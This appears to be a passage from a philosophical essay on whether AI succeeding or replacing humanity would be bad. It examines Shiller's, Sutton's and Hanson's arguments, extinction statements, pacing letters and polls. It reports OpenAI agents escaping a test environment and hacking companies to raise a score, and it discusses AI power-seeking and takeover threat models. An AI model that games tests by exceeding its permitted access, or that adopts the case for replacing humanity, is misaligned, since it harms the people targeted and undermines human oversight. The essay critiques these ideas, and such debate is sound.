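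AI systems also differ from the aliens in that they come from us. They learn from human writing, and unlike animals, they can argue with us about how we treat them. It may not always be obvious who counts as "us". Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population had always been made of silicon. He expects that we wouldn't much mind, and infers that species can't matter. Grau replies that Williams relies on the everyday idea of a human being, which has little to do with genes, and that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human.

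That answers Savulescu, but it also means that a machine could in principle become one of us. Someone who grew up, worked and married among us would be a strong candidate, whatever her brain was made of. The case is much weaker for an AI system that runs as thousands of copies in a data centre, has no childhood and need never die.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should arrange for artificial beings to replace them, without anyone being killed. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human faults such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that decay.

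Shiller then defends the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Most people already think we shouldn't make future lives much worse for a small gain, for example by continuing to warm the climate, even though our choices also affect who will be born. He sees no clear line between a duty not to choose a worse future and a duty to choose a better one.

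He argues that artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use the same land, energy and materials more efficiently. Once this is possible, he concludes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote those resources to them. His argument doesn't depend on the total view's claim that extra happy lives always add value, because it needs only the assumptions that someone will live on Earth in the future and that we can choose whether they have good lives or much better ones.

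Shiller rules out force and suicide as means of replacement. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and anyone who wanted children could have them. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty. He thinks the last humans needn't despair, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. This could answer Scheffler's infertility case, in which people lose interest in their work because nobody will come after them. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths.

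Shiller considers three objections:

- Human imperfections may give life depth, since an achievement means more when we could have failed. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already given us the ideal amount of misery.
- We could improve humans instead of replacing them. He expects this to be harder than starting afresh, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space.
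- Humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. He thinks artificial creatures could be more diverse than we are, and that people could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities.

Keeping a token number of humans, as the last reply suggests, would prevent extinction, but they would be living like pandas in a reserve, as in the earlier example. That won't reassure anyone who thinks humanity in such a reserve has already lost what matters.

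The principle about future generations also has an awkward consequence when applied to groups of humans. Suppose the people of one country reliably lead much happier lives than their neighbours. By Shiller's reasoning, the neighbours should perhaps stop having children and leave their land to the happier nation. The natural answer is that they should improve their own children's lives instead, but Shiller rejects that answer for humanity as a whole because he thinks starting afresh with AI systems would be easier. Most people would think the unhappier nation had good reason to continue even if improving its children's lives was harder than handing over its land.

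He could reply that giving up one's descendants is too great a sacrifice to require under his principle. But then it may also be too great a sacrifice to require of humanity. Whether his argument succeeds depends on how much the living would lose by having no human successors, and Scheffler and Williams both give reasons to think the loss would be large.

Shiller says that sceptics can read his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They might doubt that anyone could create artificial minds, or know that they had done so. He thinks this doubt is reasonable but precarious, because a better understanding of the mind could remove it and leave people without a moral objection.

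### Sutton on the next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a way of training AI systems by reward), thinks that AI or technologically enhanced humans will take over whatever we decide. He gave a four-step argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation controls the world, and people don't agree about how to run it.
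2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step of Sutton's argument is open to doubt. At a 2023 conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones (Rifat, *What is the future of AI alignment?*). That is too comforting, since the other human-like species have disappeared and Williams thinks our ancestors probably helped cause it. Sutton's first step is also weaker than it looks, because governments that disagree about much else have agreed to limit particular weapons.

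Even if succession were certain, that wouldn't make it good or mean that we should hurry it along. In his interview with Patel, Sutton argues separately for welcoming it. He asks us to take "the point of view of the universe", which has gone from dust to stars, to planets with life, and now to designed beings. He says humans and other living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while intelligent machines will understand their own design and be able to change it. He thinks we should be proud of starting this new stage. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls for people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

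Williams's objection is strongest here, because we cannot appeal to the universe's point of view to decide whether designed beings are better than living ones. If Sutton means only that the change is very large, an asteroid that sterilised the planet would also cause a very large change.

Sutton said we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He thought people should at least try to give AI systems good values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there were values everyone could agree on, and warned against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first. But he added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

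This condition is hard to combine with Sutton's first argument. If nobody can coordinate well enough to prevent succession, people who don't want it can't refuse. And if an AI system seized power or killed anyone to get it, the succession would fail his condition, however impressive the machines were.

### Hanson's descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people misapply a natural fear of rivals to future AI systems. He argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AI systems as descendants because they don't exist yet.

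Hanson means this literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are later things that it causes to resemble it and that tend to do the same in turn. This resemblance can pass through genes or through culture, which Hanson thinks has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. By this definition, a novel that inspires similar novels has descendants, and so does a computer virus. Advanced AI systems would be unusually worthy descendants because they are inheriting nearly all the human culture they can absorb and could spread very widely.

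One reader replied that Hanson hadn't shown why anyone should care about descendants in this stretched sense. Our instincts and traditions make us care about children, but calling computer viruses descendants doesn't make us care about them. This objection seems right. The theory may explain why creatures indulge their young, but we can't infer from it whom we ought to treat that way.

Hanson's classification also applies only until people build advanced AI systems. After that, the systems will live alongside people, perhaps for decades, and compete with them for energy and land, which will make them rivals by his definition, whatever they were before. Hanson also says the descendants most worth indulging are those who "least hurt other descendants", a standard that would count against a system that killed our children.

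Hanson has also recorded 13 conversations with people who worry about AI. Most agreed that future human-level AI systems would be a kind of descendant, and most didn't mind if later generations of humans had more power and different values. But he reports that they still objected to AI systems having more power and different values. Some doubted that machines made of different materials would be conscious. Some expected AI values to change further than human ones, because our genes keep some of our values from changing. Others thought AI would make society change too fast.

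He replies to the second group that most of the values we cherish come from culture, which we are also passing on to AI. To the third, he points out that people already approve of much faster change than their ancestors knew. He cites a poll on the social network X in which only about 14% of respondents said they would mind a technology that made society change ten times faster by producing human adults in two years instead of twenty. He concludes that the worry about speed really comes from a belief that biological humans are intrinsically special.

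The reply about culture is only partly convincing. A system can learn from human books what people value without coming to value it, just as a confidence trickster can understand honesty very well. The poll is even less convincing, because its questions don't cover machines taking power or anyone being killed. But Hanson may be right that the worry about speed rests on a feeling that humans are special. If Williams is correct, people are entitled to that feeling and don't need to disguise it.

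### Altman's merge

In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, OpenAI head Sam Altman proposed merging humans with machines to avoid having to choose between them. "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants," he wrote. He guessed that we would either work out "what a successful merge looks like" or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a simple program that starts a more complex one. He expected conflict if two species both wanted to dominate and only one could. He wrote that merging might involve electrodes in our brains, or that we might all "just become really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes the post at length.

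The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Truthdig that trying to survive by turning ourselves into software would lead to human extinction, because the resulting people would no longer be *Homo sapiens*. Torres also doubts that billionaires who controlled the technology would offer it to everyone.

The accusation overstates what Altman's post says. Altman presents merging as the alternative to fading away, and someone who befriends a chatbot is still human. Whether an uploaded person is still human depends on what "humanity" means, and Torres assumes the biological sense. The worry about who gets to merge is more serious. If most people couldn't afford to merge, or didn't want to, merging would protect a minority and leave everyone else in the position Altman feared.

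### What exactly would be bad?

In 2025, Torres examined why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone, and separated the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. During the process, eight billion people would die violently or early, which nearly everyone agrees would be terrible. People who knew what was happening might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because nobody could console them with the thought that it wasn't the end of the world.

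Torres leans, with qualifications, towards the view that humanity's absence after extinction adds nothing bad. On that view, there would be nothing to regret if a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children. Someone who agrees with Parfit or Frick would still see humanity's absence as a loss.

Worthy successors could reduce only the further loss from extinction, and the deaths would be just as bad for the people who died. Torres notes that if "humanity" includes artificial descendants, a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction". Torres thinks such a crime would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one wants to save *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

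If the machines weren't conscious, they might not be successors in the relevant sense. Their cities and discoveries could be as impressive as ours without anyone to enjoy them. Shiller suggests judging whether artificial minds are conscious as we do with animals. If they behave as we do because of similar processes in their brains, we should think they have similar experiences. But a system trained on human writing could talk about its feelings whether or not it had any, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness than an animal's.

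Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious should make people much more cautious about letting them replace humanity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would be conscious, and that a future of unconscious machines is worth nothing. For an equal number of machines to be a worthwhile exchange on average, their lives if conscious would have to be more than twice as good as ours. At a 10% chance, they would have to be more than ten times as good. If the machines turned out not to be conscious, the mistake would also go unnoticed, because no one would be left to notice it.

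### Catastrophe, indifferent change or success

The table compares three ways in which machines could inherit the Earth. In the first two, they are conscious and flourish.

| | Humans choose to have no more children, and machines flourish | Machines kill everyone, then flourish | Machines kill everyone and aren't conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's loyalty to humanity | A grave loss | A catastrophe | A catastrophe |
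| Person-affecting view | Neutral, if nobody minds | A catastrophe for those killed | Equally bad |
| Total view | A gain if the machines have more well-being in total | Possibly a gain overall, despite the deaths | The loss of nearly everything |
| Shiller's successor view | A success | Wrong, though a good future may follow | A catastrophe |

The total view gives the most alarming answer in the middle column. A person who thinks the future would be better if machines controlled it can still refuse to let them kill anyone, but she has less reason to fear a takeover than someone who expects it to destroy everything of value.

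Her attitude to risky launches changes too. The rule that a launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone must make the future at least 25% better assumes that a failed launch leaves nothing valuable. If the machines would instead build a future half as good as the human one, success would need to improve the future by only 12.5%, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If their future would be just as good as ours, any improvement would be enough, apart from the harm to people now alive. If it would be twice as good, a launch that killed everyone would be the best result.

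People's views on being replaced by AI also affect what research they want. Someone who shares Williams's loyalty to humanity wants AI systems that people can control, and may prefer that nobody builds minds that could replace us. There is more reason to study whether machines are conscious, and what would make their lives go well, for those who expect AI systems to be worthy successors.

Giving human survival absolute priority can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which beings count as human. Suppose a human civilisation faces a 1% chance of extinction each century, while a civilisation of machines, which don't need food or air, would face a 0.1% chance. People who put survival above everything else must never give up their place if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, but should hand over the Earth as soon as they safely can if it includes artificial descendants.

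## How does the appeal to survival work in the present dispute over AI?

Most public arguments about AI have so far been about whether governments should let companies keep building more powerful systems at the current pace, rather than about who should inherit the Earth. People who want to slow down or speed up both appeal to human survival, but their conclusions often don't depend on that appeal. Killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong even if nothing else of value ended with them.

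To check whether an argument against AI relies on the survival premise, we can borrow Parfit's comparison and suppose that AI would kill 99% of people and that the survivors would rebuild. If the argument is almost as strong against this disaster as against extinction, it relies on the deaths, but if it is much weaker, it relies on the survival premise or on the size of the future.

### One sentence in 2023

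On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Torres, 2023, *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, and Altman.

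Governments already treat pandemics as a priority, although no pandemic has come close to killing everyone. Even a 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Comparing AI with pandemics is therefore reasonable even if the survival of the species has no special value, and it would be just as reasonable if AI threatened to kill 99% of people rather than everyone.

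The signatories also called reducing extinction risk *a* priority, without saying what anyone should give up for it. Someone who gives survival absolute priority could sign, and so could someone who cares only about people now alive. That probably helped the statement attract so many signatures, but it also means the statement can't settle any choice between safety and another good, so Altman could sign it and go on building more powerful systems.

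### A ban on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much larger demand, that governments everywhere stop the race to superintelligence. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes their 2025 book as "unequivocal". If they are right that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, nobody needs the survival premise to agree with them, because the living would have nothing to gain from building it. Even Bostrom's calculation, which ignores future generations, counts against a launch when the risk is above 97%.

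The premise could matter more to people who think the risk is lower. Soares offers them a comparison, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Soares says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

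They would, and they wouldn't need to believe that commuters' lives outrank every other good. But closing a bridge usually just means a longer drive, and Bostrom would say that this bridge leads to the hospital. If the risk is 2% and superintelligence would give living people centuries of extra life, the danger to those people doesn't justify closing the bridge forever. It can justify a temporary closure for repairs, if the repairs lower the risk fast enough. So at the low end of Soares's range, the case for a permanent ban needs further support, such as the value of future generations, the survival premise, or people's right not to have such a risk imposed on them.

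A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 relies partly on that last reason. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

The second condition, public support, would be strange if survival had absolute priority. People would then have to build superintelligence as soon as doing so lowered the total risk of extinction, even if most of the public objected, and no majority could make building it permissible if that raised the risk. Public support matters if a dangerous launch is wrong partly because the people at risk haven't agreed to it.

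### The option to slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

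The letter doesn't mention extinction. Its signatories warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The Decoder points out that they want a working way to slow development, but don't call for a stop or a pause.

This conclusion needs very few assumptions. Someone can want a way to slow AI development without expecting to need it, or while fearing nothing worse than a wave of cyberattacks, so the signatories could have very different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. A third OpenAI employee opposed stopping altogether and promised to stay "on the side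 of eliminating death and disease".

Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because a blunter letter would have drawn fewer signatures. By one count he quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed on the first day. Soares objects that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to today's hacking incidents or to machines that replace humanity as the smartest beings on the planet.

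His objection will become more important if anyone builds the brakes. People can agree to build them and still disagree about how to use them. Someone who worries about hacking might release them as soon as companies have improved their security, while someone who worries about extinction might want to keep them on for decades.

Others soon asked for more than tools. In a letter of 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate until safety research catches up. They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and their immediate worry was that rogue AI models could endanger digital infrastructure and essential services. Eight days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside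 AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. All three would be sensible precautions against a disaster that killed a million people, so someone can support them without putting the survival of the species first.

### Survival as a reason to hurry

The simplest argument for developing AI faster is that people are dying of diseases it might cure. This argument doesn't use the survival premise, and accepting it means accepting some risk of extinction in return for longer lives.

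But people also appeal to survival to argue for speed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) catalogues the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Five guests argued that advanced AI could protect humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and other threats, and so was more likely to save us from destroying ourselves than to destroy us. Four thought that machines could carry life from Earth to other planets, where it would survive a disaster here.

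The first argument has the form of Case B, so anyone who gives survival absolute priority has to accept it if AI would remove more extinction risk than it adds. But that doesn't show that people should hurry. If launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about survival should wait decades to launch it, even if it would end other dangers that carry a 0.1% extinction risk each year.

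She should hurry if safety research achieves almost nothing, or if another danger is large and close. Even then, she might not need superintelligence. Another podcast guest argued that narrow AI systems, which people can check and control, could solve valuable problems without adding dangerous general abilities. If such a system could design vaccines quickly enough to stop an engineered plague, that plague would no longer be a reason to build anything more powerful.

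The argument from rival states is harder to classify as an appeal to survival. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei warning that authoritarian governments might build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US". Amodei signed the letter about pacing that same summer, and the two positions are consistent, since he can want everyone to slow down together without wanting his own country to slow down alone. Domination by a rival state mainly threatens freedom. It threatens survival only if the rival would be more careless, or if "survival" also means avoiding permanent tyranny.

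Two companies can end up rushing even when both put survival first. Suppose they are racing, and each would have a 5% chance of ending humanity if it worked carefully and a 10% chance if it rushed. Each believes that the other's system would carry a 20% risk. If neither can stop the other, each concludes that it must rush and win, because 10% is better than 20%. The world then faces a 10% risk, when an agreement to work carefully would have reduced it to 5%. Each company would make the same choice even if it gave survival more weight, so they need a way to check what the other is doing, which is the kind of tool the letter's signatories asked for.

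### Where the two sides part

If both sides value survival, their disagreement should be mostly about what AI will do. Koçak and colleagues tested this with nearly all of Fridman's first 493 podcast episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects and broke it into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model compared their work with the source and produced the final version. The models labelled each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. When a guest left out a premise the argument needed, the models added it.

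The researchers then formed 9,182 pairs by matching optimistic conclusions about extinction risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs as conclusions that one person couldn't consistently believe together. They looked for the premises on which each pair clashed and picked out the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled the others. The researchers did the same for arguments about AI companions and human relationships.

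| Kind of claim | Share of premises about extinction risk | Share of root disagreements about extinction risk | Share of root disagreements about AI and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 11% |
| Present facts | 39% | 19% | 7% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 11% | 30% |
| Definitions | 5% | 4% | 10% |

Only about one in nine root disagreements about extinction risk concerned values. The last column suggests that the method can find such disagreements where they exist, though the debate about relationships involved far fewer arguments. Koçak and colleagues add that a separate project, in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months, also found that the experts disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

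One example Koçak and colleagues use is the disagreement between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, and expects good AI systems to stop any that go wrong. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an extinction. Koçak and colleagues conclude that both men "treat extinction as unacceptable".

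LeCun and Yampolskiy probably do agree that human extinction should be avoided, but the researchers inferred this agreement, because the arguments they extracted from the two men contain no value judgements. The agreement also leaves open what each man would give up to avoid extinction. LeCun thinks the danger is manageable, so he never has to say whether he would accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer. If the two men came to agree about the odds, they might find that they also disagree about values.

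The human checks don't remove this doubt. Two doctoral students read 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they were checking whether each speaker had been represented fairly. They did not check whether the models had correctly identified what divided the speakers.

Philosophers also argue mostly about what AI will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Five of the argument's six premises are predictions, for example that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and that some badly designed ones will seek power. Only the sixth, that losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe, concerns the value of humanity's future.

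Thorstad disputes the reasoning behind the predictions, not the sixth premise. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, an AI system might find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower everyone. He reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

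A good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do when it is pursuing a goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies to get a better test score did something closer to robbing the bank. That is still very far from taking over the world, so the incident doesn't refute Thorstad. But evidence of this sort could change minds on either side without changing how much anyone values survival.

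### Protector or successor?

The agreement about survival is less secure when the subject is machines that might replace us. Koçak and colleagues group the podcast arguments on this subject under the question of whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. There are 20 optimistic lines of argument and 16 pessimistic ones.

Some of these speakers expect much the same future but judge it differently, so better forecasts wouldn't settle their disagreement. Optimistic guests say that machines could carry on life and the human legacy in space even if biological humans die, while pessimistic guests say that machines will outlast us because our bodies are fragile. One speaker argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pandemic, because the AI would presumably go on to do something interesting.

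Torres thinks it was already hidden in the statement of 2023, and separates three things that "extinction" could mean:

- *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- *Final extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction* happens if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Suppose an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone. This would be terminal extinction, but not final extinction, because the AI system would succeed us. It would also be normative extinction, since a universe of paperclips contains nothing that most people value. Torres argues that many influential people in AI fear only final and normative extinction, and would welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if the right digital beings came next. In *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*,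 Torres (2025) makes the same charge against people including Musk and Thiel.

Torres accepts that not everyone who signed the statement thinks this way. Those who do can still join everyone else in preventing a launch that would probably kill us all. The disagreement will matter later, if the danger passes and someone proposes building conscious machines to replace us.

### What the public wants

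Most Americans favour caution about AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restrictions, but Gallup got a similar result that spring when it surveyed about 3,000 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition from China. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly as a result, and 9% preferred faster development.

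Neither result shows how highly people value human survival. Someone may want safety rules because she fears losing her job, living under a few powerful companies or having her data stolen. Gallup's question mentioned data security.

The answers also don't establish a tolerable level of risk. Häggström's view that most people would refuse even a 1% risk is only a guess. The 30% threshold that Coleman and colleagues found among Americans is how likely extinction must be before preventing it should come first. A person could set that threshold at 30% and still refuse to let a company take a 1% risk with her life.

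To test the survival premise, a pollster would have to describe a definite benefit, such as a cure for cancer, and ask people what chance of AI killing everyone they would accept for it. She could ask another group the same question about AI killing 99% of people, with the survivors eventually recovering. If people care only about the number of deaths, the two groups should give nearly the same answer. If they give survival absolute priority, the first group should accept no added risk of extinction, while the second might accept a little risk of the lesser disaster.

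### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics think the appeal to survival does damage whatever the size of the risk. When the 2023 statement came out, Torres argued that the elite care about extinction because it would affect them too, whereas AI harms to marginalised people "don't get signatures like this". On Torres's account, marginalised people lose if AI kills everyone, but they also lose "if resources are poured into preventing hypothetical AGI dystopias", because everyone will go on ignoring them (remarks collected in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter*, 2023).

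Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harms or a benefit. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants overall were much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

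This is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make the public forget about everything else. It is weaker evidence about Torres's main complaint, which concerns resources. Even if people can worry about several problems at once, foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time to debate AI. Testing that complaint would require following budgets and laws over several years.

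*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raises a different worry, that concentrating on extinction could make more likely dangers worse. It argues that the greatest risks in the past have come from people who used technology to gather power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to do that. The rules they wanted against rogue AI could also protect them from competitors. An agreement on pacing might likewise preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began. This worry is a strong reason not to let those companies design the rules, but a much weaker reason to have no rules.

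The essay also asks why anyone should focus on extinction when AI poses other serious risks. People can support most of the measures now under discussion without that focus. Security checks, outside evaluators and a way to slow down would all be worth having even if the worst AI could do was kill a hundred million people. The employees who wrote about pacing left extinction out of their letter, and this didn't weaken their case.
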